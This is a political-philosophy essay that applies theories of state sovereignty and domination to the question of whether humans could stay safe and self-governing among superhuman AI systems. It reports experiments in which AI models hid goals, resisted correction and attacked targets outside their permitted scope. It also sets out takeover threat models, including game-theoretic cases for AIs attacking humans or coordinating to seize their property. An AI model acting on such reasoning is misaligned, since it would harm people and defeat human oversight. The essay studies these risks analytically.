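Pettit thinks only states that represent their people can claim non-domination. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *The Domination of States* that this is too narrow, because outsiders who dominate even an unrepresentative state also dominate its people in their most basic political power, the power to make their own constitution. The case of Venezuela in January 2026 supports her argument. Maduro had little claim to represent Venezuelans, but when Trump said that the United States would "run" the country, he was claiming power over Maduro's opponents as well.

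### Making interference costly

In *Republicanism*, Pettit describes two general remedies for domination. One is to give the weaker party enough power to defend itself or punish interference. The other is to put both parties under a law that neither controls. For a state, the options are its own forces, allies and enforceable rules.

In the winter of 1939–40 Finland lost land to the Soviet Union, but well over 100,000 Soviet soldiers died taking it, so Stalin had a good idea of the losses he would suffer in conquering the rest. A weak state can deter an attack without being able to win a war, if the attacker would lose more than it gained. But an army is little help against economic and diplomatic pressure, which carries less risk for the stronger state. In 1958 the Soviet Union broke off trade talks and withdrew its ambassador, and a Finnish government it disliked resigned.

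After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland also sought allies. It joined NATO in April 2023, and thirty countries promised to help defend it. But an ally strong enough to protect a state may also be strong enough to dominate it. Australia's veto over Tuvalu's other security arrangements is a mild example. Having many allies reduces this danger if no single one is indispensable. Denmark has belonged to NATO since 1949, but the United States, the alliance's strongest member, threatened it over Greenland in January 2026.

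Rules can protect weak states from both enemies and allies, but somebody has to enforce them. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, largely won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. The United States did not open its market to Antiguan firms, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Retaliation on that scale would hardly have affected the American economy, so the right to retaliate gave such a small country little power to enforce the ruling.

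A world government could enforce rules against the United States, but perhaps nobody could restrain the world government. Most republicans have preferred to keep states. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, thinks the recent debate has relied too much on non-domination and overlooked an older republican reason to favour existing states, which is that free institutions last only where citizens are virtuous and patriotic. Anna Meine, in *Free states for free citizens!?* (2022), describes republican internationalists such as Pettit, Laborde and Ronzoni as treating the state as the only setting in which citizens can be free. They can still support changes to the international order. According to *Taking back control*, Laborde and Ronzoni want one that protects states through redistribution, regulation, constitutional rules, more democracy and counter-power, which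 is the ability of the weak to push back.

### Is it only a matter of probability?

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), argue that a good theory of negative liberty can already explain what is wrong with the slave's position, because it counts what others will probably do as well as what they are doing now. The slave is less free than her neighbours because she is more likely to suffer interference. She also lacks certain combinations of options. She can insult her master or walk into town tomorrow, but probably not both. On this view, republican laws and defences are simply good ways to make interference less likely. Carter says, in a remark Skinner quotes with some irritation, that republicans have offered "a useful set of empirical hypotheses" about how to maximize ordinary liberty.

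Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who could easily subdue a nearby village but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer does not think the giant's strength alone makes the villagers unfree.

Two invented states, Arva and Brona, can help to show what is at issue. Each has a much stronger neighbour, and neither suffers any interference this year. The risk for next year has two parts:

*chance of interference = chance that the neighbour wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it wants to*

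At first neither state can resist its neighbour, so any attempt to interfere would succeed. Arva's neighbour is friendly, with a 1 per cent chance of wanting to interfere in a given year, while the chance for Brona's neighbour is 20 per cent. If these chances stay the same each year, Arva has about a 90 per cent chance of ten undisturbed years and Brona only about 11 per cent. Under a theory that counted only present interference, the two states would be equally free. Carter and Kramer can say that Brona is already less free, and to that extent their objection succeeds.

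Now suppose that Brona finds allies and buys coastal missiles, which cut its neighbour's chance of success to 5 per cent.

| | Neighbour wants to interfere | Neighbour succeeds if it wants to | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arva | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Brona, undefended | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Brona, with allies and missiles | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Arva and Brona now face the same risk, so a theory based on the total probability treats them alike. Pettit would say that Arva's neighbour still dominates it, whereas Brona has escaped most of its neighbour's domination. The difference becomes obvious if both neighbours get hostile leaders, raising the chance that they want to interfere to 50 per cent. Arva's risk then rises from 1 to 50 per cent, but Brona's only to 2.5 per cent.

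Canada had relied on American goodwill for generations when, in December 2024, Trump began to talk of making it the fifty-first state. The United States had about as much power over Canada as a year earlier, but Canadians could no longer be as sure that it would not want to use that power.

Carter and Kramer could answer that a sensible estimate of Arva's risk would have included the chance of a hostile leader from the start. That is fair, though few Canadians in 2014 would have given a useful estimate of that chance.

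Pettit replied in a 2011 article on Berlin that if a lower chance of interference makes people freer, a slave can become freer by flattering her master. Undefended Brona could likewise cut its risk to 1 per cent by voting with its neighbour at the United Nations and closing a newspaper the neighbour dislikes. It would be strange to say this made Brona freer. Carter can reply that Brona has lost a combination of options, because it can no longer both keep the newspaper and expect to be left alone. This seems right and also explains what was wrong in Finland. But it does not apply to Arva, whose neighbour demands nothing in return for its goodwill.

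Republicans disagree among themselves about Arva. Skinner insists that merely knowing they live at someone else's mercy makes people less free, even if that person never interferes or threatens to. But in a footnote he concedes that a ruler who we know will never interfere does not constrain us. He suggests that the pressure on us equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm we expect from it. If interference would do equal harm to both states, then by this formula Arva is under exactly as much pressure as the well-defended Brona, which concedes most of Carter's point. Pettit cannot make the same concession, because by his definition even the gentle giant dominates the village.

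List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, take a position between the two camps. They agree with republicans that freedom requires a robust absence of constraints, one that would survive a change in other people's wishes. But they count even a justified constraint as a loss of freedom. On their view, a fair treaty with a binding court would make Brona less free in some respects, though signing it might still be wise. This preserves Berlin's point that a sacrifice of liberty is still a sacrifice when it is worthwhile.

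Arva's government has reason to worry whichever theory is right. It cannot control the only thing that keeps its risk low, while Brona can at least maintain its missiles and alliances.

### Krasner's four meanings and James's one

Jackson's two kinds of sovereignty do not capture this difference very well. Arva and Brona have the same negative sovereignty, and the missiles would count toward Brona's positive sovereignty only as one capability among many. Other scholars have divided the subject differently.

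The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from authority inside a state. Krasner uses the name although he thinks the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the idea. Domestic sovereignty covers how a state organizes authority and how effectively its government exercises control. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the state's borders, such as goods, money, people and pollution.

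Krasner's "hypocrisy" mostly concerns Westphalian sovereignty. Rulers have usually respected the rules of recognition, but they have often violated the principle of non-intervention while praising it. Weaker rulers have also invited outsiders in, for example by letting foreign lenders supervise their budgets.

The British scholar Alan James prefers a single meaning of sovereignty. In *Sovereign Statehood* (1986), he defines it as constitutional independence, which a state has if its constitution is not part of a larger one. This is a legal condition that a state either meets or does not. Tuvalu meets it, even though it shares a king with Britain, because it has its own separate constitution.

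| Meaning | Place in Jackson's pair | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| International legal sovereignty (Krasner) | Negative: the status | Somaliland |
| Westphalian sovereignty (Krasner) | Split: the right is negative, but being one's own master in practice is positive | Egypt under Cromer |
| Domestic sovereignty (Krasner) | Positive: the capacity to govern | Somalia, for the most part |
| Interdependence sovereignty (Krasner) | Positive: one part of that capacity | DR Congo, where smugglers take gold across the eastern border |
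| Constitutional independence (James) | Negative: the legal basis for claiming the right | Bavaria |

James's test is the clearest for deciding which territories count as states, but it is little help in judging how they fare afterwards. Krasner's list is better for describing Egypt under Cromer, where domestic control improved even though the country had lost its Westphalian sovereignty. In Jackson's terms, Egypt's positive sovereignty rose in one respect and fell in another. Krasner's separate heading for borders also suits Ronzoni's example of companies that move their profits abroad, since the government of the country they move them from still controls its own police and schools.

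Even these five meanings do not deal directly with domination. Finland in 1974 was generally recognised and had its own constitution, an effective government and well-guarded borders. No Soviet officials sat in its ministries, although Krasner might say that Moscow's influence over who became president had weakened its Westphalian sovereignty. None of the five meanings would distinguish Arva, whose friendly neighbour could harm it, from a state whose neighbours could not.

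Jackson's distinction between negative and positive sovereignty still captures the difference between what other states can confer and what they cannot, which a longer list can obscure. It is less useful for judging how secure or self-governing a state is, because positive sovereignty combines making decisions with providing services, and negative sovereignty leaves out why stronger states respect the right to be left alone. Describing a weak state's position properly also requires knowing who controls the services its people receive and what would stop a stronger state that wanted to interfere.

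## Could humans keep a protected status that rests on the restraint of AI systems?

Tuvalu is far weaker than Australia, but people of similar ability govern both. Suppose instead that the stronger parties are many AI systems, each better than any person at planning, science, persuasion and war. They run factories and power stations, trade and compete with one another, and settle most of their disputes under common rules because fighting is wasteful. Several billion people still live among them.

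Human standing is the set of rights and powers that people would hold. Its negative part would be a right to be left alone, which could cover their persons, their property and perhaps whole towns or islands. Take Marta, an imaginary farmer who owns forty hectares of olive trees on a sunny hillside. An AI that runs data centres wants to cover the hillside with solar panels, and it could remove her within the hour. If she has negative standing, the AI makes her an offer and goes elsewhere if she refuses.

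Jackson developed his terms for states, so applying them here is an inference. The fit is imperfect because humanity has no single government to hold the status and it is unclear who would confer it. But Marta resembles Tuvalu in the most important respect. She cannot keep the AI off her land, so her safety depends on its restraint and that of the other AIs.

### Neighbours with a law in common

The economist Robin Hanson (a different Hanson from the one who measures state capacity) thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. He wrote *Prefer Law to Values* in 2009, after a workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country for good. They would want a new one that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence low. Few would choose it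 by its people's answers to the World Values Survey.

Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, their position will be like that of someone choosing a country to retire in. A British pensioner in Spain relies on Spanish courts and police to protect her flat and savings, and they do so under much the same law that protects Spaniards, whether or not Spaniards share her tastes or want her labour. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as among themselves, Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

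Robots could obey the law perfectly and still outbid people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer neighbours can push up the price of scarce things everybody wants, such as houses with sea views. He is less worried that they would threaten anyone's existence, since interest rates have long been high and modest savings could support many descendants. But AIs and humans might both want water and electricity, which people can't do without. If Marta's income doubles while her water bill rises twentyfold because data centres need cooling, she may have to sell the farm, though nobody has broken a law. She would still have her right to be left alone, much like the government whose tax revenue moved to a neighbour with lower rates.

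Law is also a second-best solution, even if it works. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* grants Hanson that it hardly matters whether a neighbour prefers croquet. But people who want AIs to share human values mean that the AIs should want things to go well for humans. A person benefits from trading with the world economy, but would be far better off if the whole world economy wanted above all to please them.

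Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, shares much of Hanson's optimism. He points out that people are often selfish and sometimes cruel, yet they mostly get along, even across enormous differences in wealth and power. Some groups abroad have almost no power compared with the United States, and few Americans care much about them, but they survive. Barnett expects AIs to develop within existing laws and norms and to keep most of them, including the norm against murder, unless almost all AIs have severely bad values. He thinks this is unlikely because people will try hard to make AIs ethical.

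Critics answer that survival is a low standard, and that people who could harm others with little fear of punishment, such as slaveholders and dictators, have a bad record. Barnett replies that the fear of punishment depends on laws and norms. This is true, but it does not explain why powerful AIs would keep punishing crimes against people who could do nothing for them in return.

### Why the strong might protect the weak

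In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, writes that she had assumed laws would protect humans only until AIs became much more powerful, but has partly changed her mind. If there were only one AI and one human, the AI would gain by robbing the human as soon as the property was worth more than the trouble of stealing it plus anything the human might produce with it. Grace thinks this calculation changes when there are many of each.

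She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever the strong are trying to dominate. Suppose there are ten AIs of equal power, and humans have almost none. If one AI seizes Marta's hillside, the other nine turn on it. Six of them could overrule the rest and rob all the humans, but one would have to propose this first, and any AI that heard the proposal could report it and have the proposer punished. The six would also have to consider that successfully robbing one minority would make it easier to rob another, which might include any of them. Neither deterrent requires humans to have any power, as long as the AIs have reason to fear one another.

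Grace also considers that people may leave weak minorities alone out of compassion or conformity, motives that AIs might lack. She suspects that these matter less than the difficulty of organizing a majority, and points out that even hated minorities usually fare better under law than they would without it. This seems too optimistic about cases in which a majority uses the law against a minority. In 1935 the German government stripped Jews of their citizenship, and over the next few years it took most of their property through decrees, taxes and forced sales.

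That case does support Grace's main warning, which concerns clear dividing lines. Members of a majority can turn on a minority with little planning if everybody can guess where the others will stop enforcing the law. Game theorists call such an obvious point of coordination a Schelling point. The boundary between humans and AIs might be the most obvious one in the world Grace imagines, and robbing humans would then set less of a precedent, because no other group would stand out so clearly. She would therefore like a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship among them. She thinks it would be terrible to give humans and AIs different laws, or separate systems like those of foreign nations.

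This is a reason not to model human standing too closely on sovereignty. AIs could easily recognize an island reserved for humans, with its own law, and leave it alone, but they could just as easily agree to take it. Marta would probably be safer as an ordinary owner under the same property law that protects the AIs' power stations. Weak states, too, have been safest when strong states accepted them as part of the group that a rule protects.

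### Making peace pay

Grace's argument applies only if there are many AIs that cannot fully trust one another. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a reason for restraint that would hold even if all AIs acted as one. They consider a stage before Hanson's retirement, when AIs have roughly human abilities and could win or lose a war against humanity. They examine only how such AIs would behave in pursuit of their goals, not whether they would be conscious.

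Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner may retrain or delete it, and the authorities would side with the owner if it resisted. An AI that can plan therefore has reason to disable the people who could do this, and people who foresee that have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

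| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

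Humans could try to avoid war by granting AIs a few negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted, while still making them work all day. In the model, obedient AIs get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from war, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone. But the arrangement works only because a lone attacker could win 5,000, which is enough to give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. If a lone attack were worth 3,999, no division would satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would have trouble believing the promise, since keeping it would continue to cost humans money.

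In this version humans promise restraint, but the reasoning should also apply when AIs are the stronger side. If Marta has only a right to be left alone, the AIs gain nothing by respecting it and give up a sunny hillside. As they grow more powerful, they risk less by taking the hillside.

Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies already can. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce ordinary sales like this, but a contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, because no court would be left to hear the case if an AI broke it. Both sides gain from ordinary sales. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking alone at the start.

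That sum leaves out impatience. A note in the article suggests that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only for very patient players. Suppose each side values every exchange 0.1 per cent less than the one before, perhaps because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each time that trade will end. Even an endless series of exchanges is then worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. Trade is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. AIs that made thousands of deals a day might well be that patient from one deal to the next, but they would still have to expect humans to remain useful customers for a long time.

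A known end to trade would be even worse, because cooperation in the model requires that neither side knows which exchange will be the last. If they knew, each would want to attack just before it, and then earlier still to attack before the other did. If AIs could foresee that human work would be worthless to them in ten years, they might attack sooner.

### What humans could sell

Salib and Goldstein think that human work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect, even to AIs that do everything better. They illustrate what economists call comparative advantage with the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges $300. Alice is faster, but she hires Betty because she can earn more than Betty's fee in the half hour she saves.

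An AI could copy itself, so it would be more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. If chips were scarce, it might pay people to maintain its machines and save its computing power for work it valued more. Keeping people alive takes energy but not advanced chips, so if energy were scarce, it would use up what the AI most wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave humans to starve. They hope that very capable AIs would first remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

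Marta might therefore be safe beside an AI that needed someone to look after its servers, but not beside one that needed her sunlight. Comparative advantage also implies only that some trade will benefit both sides. Marta could still earn too little to feed herself, and an AI could still gain more by taking her land than by hiring her.

War has costs even when there is no trade to lose. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But a much weaker party could secure far less. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. They would then refuse any settlement that left humans with more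 than about 2 per cent, though that might be plenty to live on.

Salib and Goldstein agree that both reasons for peace disappear for an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work. They expect few AIs to be that powerful for some time. Even with less powerful AIs, their solution has two stable outcomes, mutual trade and mutual attack, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. They hope that granting AIs legal rights early would signal that humans meant to trade.

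Studies of human trade give moderate support to Salib and Goldstein's hope. They cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other, and most of the studies they cite on trade between countries associate it with peace. But trade does not always prevent even very large wars. Britain and Germany were important customers of each other when they went to war in 1914.

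### A rule of law without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AIs could have law and property without extending either to humans. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they doubt that there would be many rival AIs. One AI might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might agree to build a single successor that pursued a combination of their goals.

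Even if there were many AIs, two of them could agree to negotiate before touching each other's property without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. An AI that took human property would not alarm the others, just as a farmer who collects eggs from his hens does not make his neighbours fear that he will rob them. This answers Grace's argument about precedents because, as she feared, the line between humans and AIs is easy to see.

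Yudkowsky and Soares also question how hard it would be for AIs to organize. AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds for honest intentions, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. In the earlier example of ten AIs, the six plotters could then worry less about informers. They could also credibly promise to stop after robbing the humans. Humans could not join these agreements because they could not tell an honest design for a mind from a fraudulent one.

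Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding law makes mice the owners of most property and requires people to obey decisions that the mice make by running across a board. They do not claim to know when or how this arrangement would collapse, but they are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, because the law would have so little to do with who could do what.

Some people who are almost as helpless as the mice do keep their property. A baby can inherit a house, and an old man with severe dementia can own one for years. Most adults respect this, and courts punish relatives who do not. But most adults love some babies, and nearly all expect to grow old, whereas an AI might have neither reason to care. Humans also wrote the law with babies and old people in mind, so AIs would have to choose to keep it once they could replace it.

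The mouse city does not prove that human property would disappear, because humans, unlike mice, would start out owning nearly everything. AIs that had always done business under human law might also find it hard to agree on a different system. But the longer the AIs coexisted, the more easily they could agree on one. Barnett's argument is most convincing for the first years of such a world, but the protection would have to last much longer.

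### A very small share of the sunlight

Perhaps humans would survive because they need so little. In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies to people who expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometres. The share that falls on the Earth is:

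*(π × 6,371²) ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) = about 4.5 parts in ten billion*

An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The gap would let through only a tiny share of the Sun's energy, but an AI that could use all the energy it collected would need some reason to give up that share. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for the same share of his fortune, which was then about $170 billion. That share comes to $77. Arnault would hardly miss it, but a stranger who asks him for $77 will probably not get it.

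AI systems might need only a very weak reason to spare humans. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care about humans a tiny amount, and that this could save them because sparing them would take so few of its resources. If an AI were willing to spend one billionth of its resources on human welfare, it could give up twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But AIs might acquire many faint preferences in training, and a faint preference about humans might not be for Marta to live as she likes on her farm. An AI could satisfy an interest in human beings by keeping a few thousand of them in something like a zoo.

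Fear could also give an AI a reason to leave humans alone. If it had even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything in a war with them, its expected loss from attacking would exceed the value of the Earth's sunlight to it. But the same arithmetic would favour an attack if humans left alone had a two-in-a-billion chance of building a rival AI that could destroy the first one. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities, so we cannot use this reasoning to predict which choice an AI would make.

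The example does show that a group is not safe just because others would lose little by sparing it. Nobody would gain much by conquering Tuvalu, and a conqueror would also have to pay soldiers and officials, face protests and neglect other business. An AI that could copy itself might have hardly any of these burdens. Its restraint would have to rest on something other than how little it stood to gain.

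### Building the restraint in

The most important difference between humans' position and that of weak states is that humans design AI systems, while Tuvalu had no part in designing Australia. Companies choose their systems' training data and which behaviour to reward, and they can test the results before selling them. They could try to produce AIs that keep off Marta's hillside because the AIs do not want to take it from her, however much they would gain by taking it.

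The AIs would still be able to take it. Marta would be in Arva's position, with a very friendly neighbour and no defences. But she would have a better reason for confidence than Arva had, because people would have deliberately shaped her neighbour's character. The strength of that reason would depend on whether they had succeeded, whether anyone could check, and whether the restraint would pass to the AIs that those AIs built.

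The philosopher David Chalmers has described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems will keep certain benign values and that any systems they create will have them too. Hanson replies in *Chalmers Reply #2* that even attempting this would require very strict control over every later generation. He thinks it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, under enforced contracts. Contracts have a much longer record than proofs about minds. But after a few generations only AIs could enforce them, so Hanson's solution also relies on AIs with law-abiding values.

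A plan for middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, shows how hard it would be to build a binding promise into AI. The plan assumes that the United States will probably develop superhuman AI first and might eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. While the middle powers still have something the Americans need, such as chips and diplomatic support against China, they would demand that the United States build its most powerful AI to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The AI could still make Americans as rich as they liked. Since conquering Britain is not an important American aim, the United States might seem to give up little in return for Britain's cooperation.

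A later American president, however, could try to escape the promise by retraining the AI, switching it off or building a stronger one without the restriction. Congress could change the law, or the air force could bomb the data centres. The promise would be binding only if none of these would work, and then the United States would have given an AI permanent control over some uses of its own army. Many Americans would think this insane. In practice, the government might hand over control gradually, perhaps without anybody noticing when it could no longer take it back.

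British inspectors would also have great trouble checking the guarantee. Besides examining how the Americans had trained the AI, they would have to judge whether it could still keep the promise if the American government and all its other AIs tried to stop it. That is more like predicting the winner of a civil war than testing software. Middle powers would have less to bargain with the longer they waited to ask for the guarantee.

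Humanity as a whole would face a similar choice between a restraint that people can revise and one that they cannot. If engineers can revise it, then any government, criminal or AI that gains control of the training can remove it. If nobody can revise it, any mistake in it becomes permanent. Suppose that AIs may never take human property without the owner's consent. A system far more persuasive than any human could talk Marta into giving away her farm without breaking the rule. People would want to correct the rule, but its protections against tampering would prevent them.

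An off-switch is a more modest safeguard, and it leaves people able to correct their mistakes. Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that giving AIs rights would make it unlawful to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could grant AIs rights and still allow them to be switched off. They distinguish deleting an AI from suspending it while keeping a full copy of its state. They compare suspension to quarantine or detention before trial, which the law permits for humans even though humans have a right to life. They also think that a system with legal rights might be more willing to accept suspension than one that expected deletion.

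Salib and Goldstein would let AIs hold property but deny them rights to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. They also suggest letting an AI keep its property and contracts only if it does not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

All these safeguards help most while humans can still enforce them. An AI more capable than every human institution would obey an off-switch or a ban on copying itself only if it chose to. Alexander and Simon compare a cooperative AI to a suspect who comes in willingly, which is a fair comparison as long as the police could also have made an arrest. If humans couldn't force the AI to comply, the off-switch would be another form of designed restraint, and Marta would depend on the AI's willingness to let people use it.

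### Have AI systems kept within limits so far?

Existing AI systems provide some evidence of how well developers can build in restraint, and the results are mixed at best. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments from 2024 in which AI models sometimes hid goals that their developers did not want or resisted attempts to change them. Researchers designed those experiments to bring out such behaviour and ran them on models much weaker than today's.

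In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra without some of the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public users, so the result reflects the model's own restraint more than the risk to an ordinary user. The more capable model stayed within its limits less often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

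None of this means that the models wanted to harm anybody, since an agent can exceed its instructions by pursuing a task too single-mindedly. But Marta would still lose her hillside if an AI took it because it was too intent on building data centres. And OpenAI could have switched GPT-4 off at any moment, whereas Marta's protection would have to hold among AIs that no company could switch off.

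## Could humans keep the capacity to govern themselves, or only its benefits?

A right to be left alone would protect Marta's olive trees, but it would not give her a doctor, a road or a pension. AI systems might supply all three better than any ministry ever has. But if people could no longer decide what the systems did, Marta would be like the East Timorese under UN administration, who received services that somebody else directed.

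That power to decide would be the positive part of human standing. An AI that seized control would end it at once. People might also lose it slowly, even if every AI obeyed them.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy something. The more important reason, in its view, is that none of the three has ever been able to run without people. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so he has some reason to keep them alive, trained and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

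If AI systems can do the work instead, that reason weakens. Companies, officials and consumers can bring this about just by continuing to choose whatever is cheaper or better, even if no AI plots against anybody.

In the United States, payments for work make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People mostly earn their money by working and spend it on things they want, so businesses make those things. If AI takes over most work, most of that money will go elsewhere, and businesses will produce for whoever has it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. An AI that could do almost any mental work might do the new tasks as well.

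Competition would push companies this way. A firm that had a person check every decision could lose business to one that did not. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but not for software. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, leaving fewer skilled people to hire. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so workers might see little reason to worry until quite late.

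There is little sign of a collapse yet. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, interviewed 58 of its business customers for *Working with AI*, a report it published in November 2026. According to HeadTopics, employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of the 58. About two-thirds said they had cut hiring because of AI, while ten said they had increased it. An AI company's customers don't represent the whole economy, but slower hiring is roughly what one would expect first if the argument were right.

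Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has depended on people in another way, because a harmful idea could spread but could not outlive the people who held it. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. AI systems can already write, recommend and summarize songs and articles, so an idea might one day spread among such systems without doing people any good.

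Kulveit and colleagues give a nearly harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

If AI systems produced most of a culture, the people living in it would not necessarily be miserable. The paper compares them with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

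For states, public finances show the argument most clearly. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 70 comes from what people earn and spend. A general strike that halves that 70 costs the government 35. If AI companies later supply 95 and people only 5, the same strike costs the government 2.5, so it can afford to wait for the strike to end.

Governments also need people to enforce their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed the next day. AI police might not refuse such an order, and AI surveillance might identify the organizers of a protest before it began. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI to tell them what the laws meant. Elections could continue and ministers could still sign bills, but a government that disregarded the voters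 would have less and less to fear from them.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can become less answerable to their people because they tax them so little. The evidence is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, and Botswana and Timor-Leste hold competitive elections while living largely on diamonds and oil. But all three, like every oil state so far, still need human soldiers, teachers and clerks, so the comparison may understate the danger from states that could do without them.

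### How each loss could make the others worse

Voters could respond by taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money. This would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on the government just when the government needed them least. Taxpayers can threaten to stop paying, but people who live on a state income have nothing similar to withhold, and the state can threaten to cut off their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting a burden, because the economic remedy relies on a state that is itself becoming less answerable.

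Protecting culture involves a similar risk. A government that shielded its citizens from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counted as manipulation, which would give it great power over what they heard about the government itself. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Friendlier laws and public opinion would then raise their profits further.

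The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest include measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit has drawbacks that give companies and countries a reason to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

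Their argument is more convincing about how people could lose influence than about how quickly or how much they would lose. It depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything, and on governments still failing to cooperate once the effects are visible. Governments do sometimes accept costly limits together. From 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though fairly cheap substitutes made this easier. It is hard to imagine a substitute for AI that would give a country the same wealth and military strength.

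### Approving what nobody can check

Suppose an AI at a small country's benefits agency reads each claim, gathers the evidence and drafts a decision, which the law requires an official to approve. If she has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. She has full authority to refuse, but she will rarely find a reason to, because everything she knows about the claim comes from the AI's summary.

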